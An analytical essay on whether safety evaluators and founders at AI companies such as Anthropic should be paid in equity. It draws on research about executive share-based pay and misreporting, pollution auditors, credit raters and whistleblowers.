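People outside an AI company may also find a shareholder's warning *less* convincing, because they often can't tell whether talk of danger hurts the company or advertises how powerful its products are. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, made a point of telling Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his equity vested. Inside a company, everyone knows what a delay would cost, so an evaluator with shares can at least tell her colleagues that she will lose money along with them.

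### Who should give up equity

Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a grantmaking organization to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. When Scholl asked why he was comfortable taking equity, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would go far to remove it. He then separated several questions that people tend to run together:

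1. Should everyone at the leading AI companies get cash instead of equity?
2. If not, should safety staff at least get cash, with total pay comparable to that of their colleagues?
3. If companies do neither, should they pay safety staff substantially less than other employees?
4. If companies change nothing, should people put informal pressure on safety staff to take very large pay cuts voluntarily?

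A common argument for equity is that lower pay would drive talented people away from safety work. Carlsmith suspects that many strong AI researchers are somewhat interested in safety but also care a lot about money, and that a big pay gap would put them off. This is a good reason to answer no to the third question and to be wary of the fourth. It is a weak objection to the second, which Scholl proposed, because safety staff would earn about as much as before.

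Carlsmith treated his own decision as a separate matter. He planned to accept the equity for the time being and reconsider as he learned more about the job. His reasons included the donations he could make, his family's security, and the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects. If a company offers no cash in place of equity, an employee who refuses it bears the full cost of removing the conflict of interest, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A company that wants unbiased evaluators can therefore hardly rely on them to refuse equity voluntarily.

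### The founders' pledges

Some of this money may go to charity. The 80% of their stock that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away was worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Canelakes points out that they can revoke the promise and haven't decided when to give the money or who will get it.

Outsiders can't count on the pledges to shrink a founder's personal stake, since he can change his mind at any time before he hands over the stock. If he does give it away, he keeps a say in the founders' controlling vote as long as he still holds 2% of the main-class shares he had at the flotation, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

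That rule weakens one excuse for keeping the stock. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Holden Karnofsky discussed why his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, hadn't given up all her equity. One reason was that it carried important voting rights. He also thought that selling it would do little for his own impartiality, because he would still be married to the company's president.

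The pledges may also shift much of the conflict of interest to charities. Suppose a safety finding would lower the share price by 4%, costing a founder with $20 billion in stock $800 million. If he keeps his pledge, he loses $160 million and the causes he supports lose $640 million. If he also believes those causes save a life for every $5,000 they receive, he would expect the finding to result in 128,000 fewer lives saved. That might trouble him far more than losing part of a fortune he could never spend.

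A consistent altruist would count the people the model might hurt as well as the donations he could lose. This makes him a better overseer than the shareholders in Jensen and Meckling's theory, who care only about their wealth. But he can calculate the lost donations from the share price and can only guess at the harm from the model, so he could easily give the more precise number too much weight.

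Anthropic's donation program for employees can increase the amount they have at stake. For each share that longer-serving employees pledge, the company donates three more, on up to half of their equity. An employee with $10 million in stock who pledges the maximum would send $20 million to charity and keep $5 million. A 4% fall in the stock's value would cost her and her charities $1 million in total, compared with $400,000 if she had pledged nothing. Pledging halves her personal stake, but if she cares as much about the charities' money as her own, it more than doubles her overall conflict of interest.

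One Anthropic employee, who made a legally binding pledge to donate half their equity, argued that giving up the rest would barely change their incentives. Their colleagues would give far more to similar causes, so an altruist there would want the company to prosper even if they owned no shares. If that is right, paying altruistic evaluators in cash would remove less of the conflict of interest than Scholl hoped.

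Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand, though they don't expect the money immediately. A malaria charity that wants Anthropic's share price to rise has little influence over AI safety, but a research group that studies AI companies is a bigger worry because it may hesitate to criticize the source of its donors' wealth. Donors could still choose to fund critics, as some drug company employees do.

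The charitable part of the conflict weakens greatly once someone sells the stock and invests the money elsewhere. Giving the stock away isn't enough. Dario Amodei has moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it. Lichtenberg notes that Amodei no longer owns those shares but still votes them. A smaller pledge that bound the founders to a schedule of sales would reduce the conflict more than a larger one they can revoke.

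### Facts that would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about how AI companies work in practice. Greenblatt thought a key question was whether the main danger is that evaluators won't report risks or that their colleagues won't respond when they do. Paying evaluators in cash helps with the first problem, while giving them shares might help with the second. A company could investigate by asking evaluators for anonymous risk estimates and comparing them with the official reports and the decisions that followed. If the anonymous estimates were much higher than those in the reports, evaluators would be holding back. If the reports gave equally high estimates and the company released the models anyway, the problem would be the evaluators' credibility or the company's priorities.

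Nobody in this debate has shown that colleagues take a shareholder's warning more seriously. An easy test would be to show engineers the same warning and tell only half of them that its author stands to lose money.

People also disagree about how much holding shares biases sincere judgement. Experiments on other professionals can help measure this. The employee with the binding pledge thought equity accounted for only a tiny part of their own bias. If the employee is right, switching to cash would do little good, but also little harm.

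Whether offering shares helps recruit evaluators may vary between companies and with the share price. A company could offer new evaluators a choice between shares and cash of equal value, then see how many good candidates choose the cash and how many it would lose if it stopped offering shares.

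## Whether share-based pay changes what executives do and report

The best evidence on how shares affect behavior comes from company executives, because listed companies have to publish their top managers' pay and US boards changed that pay a great deal. A typical US chief executive's exposure to the share price tripled between 1980 and 1994, then doubled by 2000. Boards hoped that executives with more at stake would waste less of the shareholders' money. Critics worried that these executives would also try to make the company look better than it was.

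Most of the research that followed is about misreporting, or publishing accounts that give a false picture of the company. An executive preparing accounts is in a similar position to an evaluator testing a model, because both may have to report news that lowers the value of their own shares.

### Room for judgement in the accounts

A company's reported profit depends partly on its managers' estimates. If it sells machines on credit, it counts the sales as income immediately, and managers must estimate how many customers will never pay. An optimistic estimate raises that year's profit. Accountants call the gap between reported profit and cash flow *accruals*. Large accruals are often legitimate, but managers can also use them to mislead.

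Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, tested whether accruals were larger at companies whose chief executives had more riding on the share price. They measured each chief executive's stake with a ratio:

incentive ratio = gain from a 1% rise in the share price ÷ (that gain + salary + bonus)

A chief executive with $50 million in shares gains $500,000 from a 1% rise in the share price. If her salary and bonus come to $1 million, that gain is one-third of the $1.5 million total.

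The data covered US companies from 1994 to 2000. Among those with less than $1 billion in assets, a quarter of chief executives had a ratio below 8.3% and a quarter had one above 34.5%. A ratio of 34.5% rather than 8.3% was associated with extra accruals worth about 2% of assets, after adjusting for company size, age, industry and several other traits. That would be $10 million at a company with $500 million in assets. At larger companies, the same difference in the ratio was associated with extra accruals of only about 0.4% of assets.

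Executives also sold more shares when accruals were high. Chief executives normally sold shares worth about 0.12% of their company in a year, but they sold roughly another 0.15% in years when accruals were in the top tenth, even after similar adjustments.

After the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Xerox, the company corrected its accounts for 1997 to 2001, removing $2.1 billion of revenue and $1.4 billion of profit. While profits were inflated, its chief executive exercised options worth more than $20 million, almost three times as much as in the previous five years.

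Large accruals don't prove that anyone cheated. Fast-growing companies tend to have large accruals and to pay in shares and options, so growth could explain some of the link between the two. Bergstresser and Philippon adjusted for how highly investors valued each company's prospects, but accepted that they couldn't rule out growth as an explanation.

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is a more direct sign of trouble. In *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, Burns and Kedia (2006) found that companies were more likely to misreport when the value of their chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for ordinary shares, restricted stock, long-term bonuses or salary. An early draft, *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?*, used restatements announced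 between January 1997 and June 2002. Restatements are also imperfect evidence, because they reveal only the errors that somebody found, some of which are honest mistakes.

### Comparing similar chief executives

A company that pays its chief executive heavily in shares may differ from other companies in many ways that affect its accounts. To limit the effect of these differences, Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, used the company's size, growth prospects, debt and board, and the chief executive's time in the job, to predict how much equity each chief executive would have. They then paired chief executives with nearly the same predicted equity but different actual amounts.

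This gave them 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005. For each pair, they checked which company had accounting trouble: a restatement linked to manipulation, a shareholder lawsuit over its accounts, or an SEC enforcement action.

Before the matching, lawsuits and enforcement actions were more common where chief executives had more equity. After it, that link disappeared, and some results showed the opposite. The researchers sorted chief executives into five groups by the size of their equity stake. In pairs from neighboring groups, 119 of the companies whose chief executives had more equity published accounts the next year that they later had to restate, compared with 153 of their matches. In pairs from the top two groups, the SEC alleged manipulation at nine companies in the top group and 29 in the second.

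These results support the view that shares make executives more careful with other people's money, but they depend on whether the researchers matched chief executives on the right characteristics. Boldness, for example, is not on record, and it might affect both the pay a chief executive accepts and her willingness to cheat. The researchers therefore calculated how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to make a result statistically insignificant. For the SEC cases, it would have to make one chief executive in each pair about six times as likely as the other to be the one with less equity. For one of the restatement results, making her 1.4 times as likely would be enough.

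The period studied also matters. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to an older set of SEC cases, the chief executives with the most equity had *more* cases against them, though a fairly small unmeasured difference could have produced that result. Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, so executives with large stakes may have become more cautious just as the newer data began.

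### Delta and vega

Some of the disagreement may come from treating shares and options as the same thing. Both gain value when the share price rises, but some options also gain value when the price becomes more volatile, meaning that it swings more widely. Economists measure these two sensitivities separately:

- **Delta** is the change in the value of an executive's holdings when the share price rises by 1%.
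- **Vega** is the change in their value when the share's volatility rises by one percentage point.

The table compares a share that trades at $100 with an old option to buy one at $10 and a new option to buy one at $100. At first, the share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 next year. The possible prices then widen to $70 and $130, which leaves the average at $100.

| Holding | Average value if the price ends at $90 or $110 | Average value if it ends at $70 or $130 | Gain from wider swings | Gain if $90 and $110 become $91 and $111 |
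|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $100 | $100 | $0 | $1.00 |
| One option at $10 | $90 | $90 | $0 | $1.00 |
| One option at $100 | $5 | $15 | $10 | $0.50 |

The gain from wider swings is a rough guide to vega, and the last column is a rough guide to delta. The new option has a high vega because its holder does not lose when the share price falls, while the old one behaves like a share.

A new option seems to have a low delta, but it is also cheap. A company could give an executive $1,000 of equity as 10 shares or 200 new options. If both possible prices rise by $1, the shares gain $10 and the options gain $100. If the swings widen, the shares gain nothing and the options gain $2,000. Executives with many new options can therefore have both a high delta and a high vega, and a researcher who measures only delta may attribute the effects of vega to delta.

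The difference matters because misreporting is a gamble. Suppose the executive inflates the company's profits. There is a 60% chance that nobody notices and the share ends the year at $120, and a 40% chance that the SEC finds out and the share falls 38%, to $62. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research in which 38% was the average loss after SEC enforcement.

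The average price is now $96.80, so an executive who keeps her shares can expect to lose $3.20 on each by cheating, which gives her a financial reason to be honest. An executive with new options has a reason to cheat, because each option pays $20 if nobody notices and nothing otherwise, which raises its average value from $5 to $12. Both would gain from cheating if they could sell before anyone found out.

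A large delta, meaning that an executive's wealth is highly sensitive to the share price, can encourage or discourage misreporting. She gains more from an inflated price but also loses more if she is caught, which may deter her if she is cautious. A high vega, meaning that her wealth rises sharply with the share price's volatility, only encourages misreporting, because it rewards risk.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with data on 2,446 US companies from 1992 to 2009. They measured the average delta and vega of each company's five highest-paid executives and looked for unusual accruals, restatements related to fraud or misrepresentation, and SEC enforcement actions. When they considered only delta, they found more misreporting at companies where it was high, as several earlier researchers had. Once they accounted for vega too, misreporting was still linked to vega but, in nearly every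 test, no longer to delta.

The effect was large compared with how rare misreporting is. On average, 3% of companies had a fraud-related restatement for a given year. Going from the lowest tenth of vega to the highest raised that chance by three percentage points. It also raised the chance of an SEC enforcement action, which averaged 2%, by two points. The link also held within individual companies across years, so it can't come only from lasting differences between companies.

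Vega doesn't seem to explain everything. An option is "in the money" when its exercise price is below the share price, and options deep in the money have little vega. *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) found that misstatements were much more likely when a chief executive had very large holdings of in-the-money options. Armstrong and colleagues also found more restatements where executives had more of these options, even after accounting for vega. However, *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found more manipulation among chief executives who had more out-of-the-money options and less stock, which fits the vega explanation better.

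Most equity at Anthropic consists of RSUs and old options with very low exercise prices, so it has very little vega, meaning that its value barely depends on how volatile the share price is. Its holders have as much to lose from a fall in the price as to gain from an equal rise.

Elon Musk's milestone awards at SpaceX are more like new options. Until the company reaches the required value, a risky decision might win him an award but can't make the award worth less than nothing. He would still lose money on his ordinary shares if the decision turned out badly.

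### Equity that is about to vest

How long executives expect to keep their shares may matter as much as how many they have. An executive who will sell next month could gain far more from propping up the price this quarter than one who plans to hold her shares for 20 years.

Researchers can't simply compare executives who sell shares with those who don't, because executives choose when to sell. A chief executive might sell because the company has run out of promising research projects. The company would also cut its research budget around the same time, but the sale wouldn't have caused the cut.

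Vesting dates help to separate the effect of share-based pay from the effect of a company's investment opportunities. A board that grants shares in 2005 can't know what research opportunities the company will have when they vest in early 2009. Executives often sell equity soon after it vests, so if companies repeatedly cut investment in quarters when a lot of their chief executive's equity vests, the chance to sell is a likely cause.

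*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that spending on research and on buildings and equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity was due to vest. Companies also gave more positive earnings guidance in those quarters, and analysts raised their forecasts. Cutting research raises profit quickly because US companies generally have to count research as a cost straight away, while any benefits come years later.

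The method is better than comparing companies with different pay, but a board might set a vesting date to match the expected end of a project, when spending would fall anyway. Spending cuts also aren't always bad for the company, since some research isn't worth funding.

Executives can also time the release of good news. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) used vesting schedules to predict the months when chief executives would sell shares. In those months, companies released about 20% more discretionary news, meaning news they could choose when to publish, than in other months. The increase was in positive news, and news that companies had to release did not increase similarly. The share price rose briefly, and chief executives sold soon afterwards.

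*The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) reports that some chief executives sold their own stock shortly after using company money to buy back shares. Companies often justify buybacks by saying their shares are too cheap, but an executive who believed that would have good reason to keep her own.

AI companies similarly decide when to announce a model, and often how much safety testing to finish first. Anthropic's employees may be able to sell more of their stock once the company reports its results for 2026, so they would gain from a successful launch just before then and lose from an alarming safety finding. Outsiders could check whether companies tend to launch models before such dates and publish bad news after them.

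Vesting matters less to Dario and Daniela Amodei because their new RSUs are tiny compared with the shares they already own. Researchers would learn more from the dates when the Amodeis and the other founders can sell their existing shares.

### Bank chief executives in 2008

If large shareholdings make leaders careful, banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have come through the 2008 financial crisis better than others. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) tested this in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. They compared chief executives' incentives at nearly 100 large US banks at the end of 2006 with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

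"Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis" found no evidence that banks did better in the 2008 financial crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options or cash bonuses didn't do worse than the rest. The chief executives hadn't sold their shares ahead of the crisis, and they lost an average of about $30 million each.

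Those losses suggest that most of them didn't see the crisis coming. They may have taken risks that they thought were good for shareholders. Having more shares gives a leader a reason to avoid a disaster she expects, but doesn't necessarily help her foresee one.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argued that executives' losses when a bank fails should be weighed against the money they had already taken out. They studied the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns executives received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman executives about $1 billion. Both groups received more than their shares had been worth at the start of the period. They lost a great deal when their banks failed, but were still well ahead over the nine years.

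These findings are compatible. The executives probably didn't expect a collapse, but years of bonuses and share sales could still have made risky business attractive to them. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann covered only two banks and didn't claim to show that pay caused the failures. Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied more banks, but only in a single crisis that hit nearly all banks at once, so luck could account for some of the differences between them.

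Shareholders' interests were also a poor guide to what was safe for everyone else, because creditors and taxpayers bore part of the loss when a bank's bets failed.

Anthropic's founders have cashed out a much smaller share of their wealth than the Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had. They took nearly $2 billion out of the flotation, between 1% and 2% of what their stakes were worth at the offer price. But that is almost $300 million each before tax, so they would still be very rich if the company failed.

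### Harm to people outside the company

Inflated accounts mainly hurt investors, while AI safety is largely about harm to other people. *Executive Compensation and Misconduct* (Minor, 2016) looks at environmental damage, a closer comparison. It finds that high-powered executive pay, which rises and falls steeply with the company's performance, can increase the odds of breaking environmental law by 40% to 60%. A company that would otherwise have a 10% chance of breaking the law would then have a 13% to 15% chance. Such pay can also more than double the amount of harm.

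This suggests that DuPont's decision to keep polluting wasn't an exception. But boards don't assign pay contracts at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that chooses strong pay incentives. Environmental lawbreaking is also easier to identify than reckless AI development, much of which may be legal.

### From listed companies to AI companies

People at leading AI companies can have far more at stake than the executives in these studies. Dario Amodei's incentive ratio is more than 99%, because a 1% rise in Anthropic's share price would add about $230 million to his wealth. In Bergstresser and Philippon's data, the average for chief executives of larger companies was 24%.

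An evaluator with $10 million in stock and a $400,000 salary gains $100,000 when the share price rises 1%, which is 20% of that gain and her salary combined. Her pay depends on the share price nearly as much as a typical chief executive's did in the 1990s. Research on executives may therefore apply to AI safety staff more than one would expect from their job titles, although an evaluator has much less power to move the price.

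This evidence is a less reliable guide to the founders. In the data that Armstrong and colleagues used in 2013, top executives held an average of 1.3% of their company, close to the 1.4% that each Anthropic founder holds. But half of those companies were worth less than about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic is worth more than 1,000 times that. A person with $20 billion may care less about gaining another billion than about being proved right or beating a rival.

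Safety reports also leave more room for judgement than accounts do. Accountants work to detailed rules, outside auditors check the results, and the SEC can force a correction. AI companies have much more freedom to choose which dangers to test a model for, how thoroughly to test for them and what counts as a pass.

The quality of checking seems to make a large difference. In *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, Jayaraman and Milbourn found that chief executives' equity was linked to misreporting only at companies whose auditors had little expertise in the industry. If the same is true of AI, a company might be able to let its leaders keep their shares as long as skilled outsiders checked its safety claims.

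In the restatements that Armstrong and colleagues studied, misreporting went undetected for an average of two years and seven months. During the misreported years, executives at those companies made twice as much from exercising options as executives elsewhere. AI companies often replace a model within months, so a model might be off the market, and the people who approved it might have sold their shares, before anyone discovered that its safety report was too optimistic.

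## Whether pay changes the judgement of people hired to check others

A risk evaluator checks other people's work, so she has more in common with an auditor or a credit rater than with an executive who publishes misleading accounts of his own work. Auditors and raters often have conflicts of interest because the business they check also pays them. The best evidence on what happens when that payment changes is a randomized trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

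### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator. A firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can revoke the license of an auditor who files false reports.

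*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly $800. So many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

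These auditors earned cash fees but still had a strong conflict of interest, because a factory that disliked its report could hire another auditor. Scholl's proposal to pay AI evaluators in cash wouldn't solve this problem.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed five things:

| Feature | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
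|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Random draw |
| Source of the fee | The factory | A central fund |
| Size of the fee | Negotiated, about $480 on average | Fixed at $900 in the first year, whatever the findings |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced second measurements of 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 an audit |

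Engineers from independent colleges did the re-checks, taking the same measurements in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average fee at $900.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked some factories that had kept the usual arrangement. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false figure looks believable.

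Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual arrangement were false passes, compared with about 5% under the reformed one. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the difference wasn't due to better auditors taking the better-paid work.

Factories with more honest audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, with most of the drop in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group had a large influence on this estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

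The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, compared with under 10% where the excess was less than 50%.

Honest reports helped only where somebody was likely to act on them. They would not help at an AI company whose leaders ignore warnings, however it pays its evaluators.

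### Why payment can't take all the credit

The trial was too small to test each change separately, so the reformed factories got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked well alone. Without re-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings. Without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still have attracted more customers.

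The accuracy bonus was also probably too small to work alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about $520 more than inventing them, but the highest and lowest fees differed by only $350. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have cheated. Fear of losing later work, or her license, probably provided the rest of the incentive.

Auditors at the reformed factories reported more pollution from the start, when they all earned the same flat fee. Their readings jumped again when bonuses began at the beginning of the second year. This suggests the bonuses helped, but all of these auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could be responsible.

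An AI company could copy much of this design. Someone outside the product team could decide who tests each model, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. The parallel is closest for outside evaluators funded by the companies they test.

An AI safety evaluation is harder to re-check than a measurement of wastewater pollution, because wastewater contains a definite amount of pollution. Repeating a safety test can show whether the evaluator ran it and reported the result faithfully, but not whether she chose the right test.

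### Bias that accuracy pay doesn't remove

An auditor who reports a measurement she never took knows the report is false, so the threat of a re-check can make her stop. That threat may have less effect on people who sincerely believe their own biased judgements.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set a bias aside when they have a reason to. In one experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. After giving their public reports, the advisers each privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was really worth. An adviser earned an extra $3 if this private estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

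The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Moore and colleagues also varied the advisers' pay. Some got a flat $9. Others got $3 plus a commission of 50 cents for each $1 million by which the sale price favored their client, which is a little like owning shares. The rest got $3 and could receive up to $10 more if their client gave them more business. The form of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even the advisers on a flat fee, who most resemble evaluators paid in cash, gave valuations that favored their client.

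This result only weakly challenges the case for cash pay. The experiment split 56 advisers across six combinations of role and pay, about nine people in each, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The sums were also tiny, since an $8 million change in the sale price changed the pay of an adviser on commission by $4.

In another experiment, all the advisers got a flat $9. Some never met their clients, while others sat beside them or chatted with them first. Those who never met their clients were biased in the clients' favor by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

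Moore and colleagues found a similar bias in professionals when they gave 130 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases. Auditors who imagined being hired by the company they were auditing approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. All the auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a criminal conviction, and their consent forms mentioned auditor bias.

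*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An evaluator who spends months helping engineers prepare a launch may come to share their view of the model, regardless of how the company pays her.

The advisers in these experiments were biased even in private, so comparing evaluators' anonymous risk estimates with their official reports wouldn't reveal a bias in what the evaluators sincerely believe.

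### Directors with shares

A company's audit committee is a group of directors who appoint the outside auditor and oversee the audit. Independence rules forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, but many people think audit committee members should own shares in their company so that they will look after shareholders' interests.

*Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) tested this view in a laboratory market. Some participants playing committee members received only cash, while others were paid according to the wealth of either current or future shareholders. If a share is worth $10, a current shareholder would like a report that lets them sell it for $12, and a future shareholder would like one that lets them buy it for $8.

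Participants paid in cash were the most objective. Those whose pay depended on current shareholders favored them at the expense of future shareholders. Tying pay to future shareholders instead reversed this bias but did not remove it.

A bias toward caution might be welcome in AI safety, but it is hard to predict when shares would make someone cautious. An evaluator awaiting a grant of a fixed dollar value would get more shares if the price were low on the grant date. Once she had them, she would want the price to rise.

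Other research is more favorable to paying people in shares. *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements* (2012) describes an experiment in which 56 experienced audit committee members considered a dispute between a company's managers and its auditor. They were more likely to support the auditor if their hypothetical pay included long-term stock options. The options seem to have had this effect by making members think more about whether the accounts were fair to shareholders.

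Magilke and colleagues measured bias directly, whereas the other experiment measured whether committee members sided with the auditor, which they can do without being objective. A director who thinks harder about what is fair to shareholders may also give no more thought to strangers whom an AI model could hurt.

### Who pays the credit rater

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The two best-known agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds it rated, and S&P followed in July 1974.

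*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers, four years after Moody's did. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market would have affected Moody's ratings as well, so the change in who paid S&P is a more likely cause of the rise.

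S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. This saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied companies whose loans become more expensive when their credit rating falls. Rating agencies were slower to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise the companies' borrowing costs, especially if the companies were among the agency's most profitable clients. This continued even after the agencies' recent settlements of lawsuits by the US government.

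Making investors pay for ratings again wouldn't guarantee neutrality, because an investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), their client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Similarly, an evaluator paid by a rival developer to test an AI's safety might have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

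### The next job

Credit analysts often leave rating agencies for better-paid jobs at companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found that before leaving, these analysts gave their future employers ratings that were inflated compared with other agencies' ratings. The analysts showed no sign of inflating their ratings of other companies, so they weren't simply lenient.

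The prospect of a better job can also improve an analyst's work. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who gave 24,406 ratings to securities backed by bundled loans between 2000 and 2009. More than a quarter of them later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% more likely to get such a job.

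Kempf tested whether Moody's analysts worked harder when they had a better chance of a bank job, using sudden changes in bank hiring and departures by colleagues who had joined in the same year. A one standard deviation increase in an analyst's chance of being hired by a bank improved her accuracy by 38% to 44%.

Kempf also found that an analyst who was optimistic about a bank's deal was more likely to get a job at that bank. ProMarket reports that analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's, which fits what Cornaggia and colleagues found. Analysts had reason to impress banks in general with their skill and to favor the one they were about to join.

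Kempf therefore suggests that barring analysts from joining companies they have recently rated would do less damage than barring them from joining any bank. A similar rule could stop evaluators at outside institutes from joining a developer whose models they had recently tested. But there are few leading AI developers, and if an institute tested all of them, the rule would bar its evaluators from many of the best-paid jobs in their field.

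An evaluator who stays with her employer still has promotion to think about. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to get promoted. Analysts whose rating changes gave the market useful information were also more likely to be promoted, unless those changes caused large falls in price.

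An AI company could create the same incentive without intending to. Its managers might want accurate evaluators and still prefer to promote those who rarely delay a launch. Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares wouldn't remove this pressure, and might make promotion matter more to them, because they would no longer gain from a rising share price.

### Staff who could blow the whistle

Many problems are discovered because ordinary employees report them. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) investigated whether stock options discourage such reports. They looked at 784 lawsuits that shareholders brought against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011 over misleading accounts.

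During the alleged misreporting, the companies granted options on an average of 2.49% of their shares to ordinary staff, compared with 2.17% before the misreporting and 1.67% after it became public, according to a summary by Posner (2016). A comparison group of companies granted an average of 1.62%.

Among companies that misreported, those where an employee blew the whistle had granted fewer stock options during the misreporting, at 1.37% of shares compared with 2.44% at the others. Their employees also held fewer options in total, at 3.47% compared with 6.14%. One explanation is that managers bought employees' silence with options, which would lose much of their value if the misreporting came out.

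Other explanations are possible. A fast-growing company might grant many options and have contented staff who seldom complain. Managers who had inflated the share price might also find options a cheap way to pay people. Call and colleagues admit that their evidence is circumstantial because they couldn't see why employees spoke up or stayed silent. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agrees and finds the evidence puzzling in several respects.

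When Anthropic went public, its employees held stock and options worth roughly 15% of the company, more than twice the 6.14% that employees held in options at the companies without whistleblowers. Technology companies commonly pay in equity, so this doesn't mean Anthropic is buying silence. But if equity does keep people quiet, the effect could be large at Anthropic.

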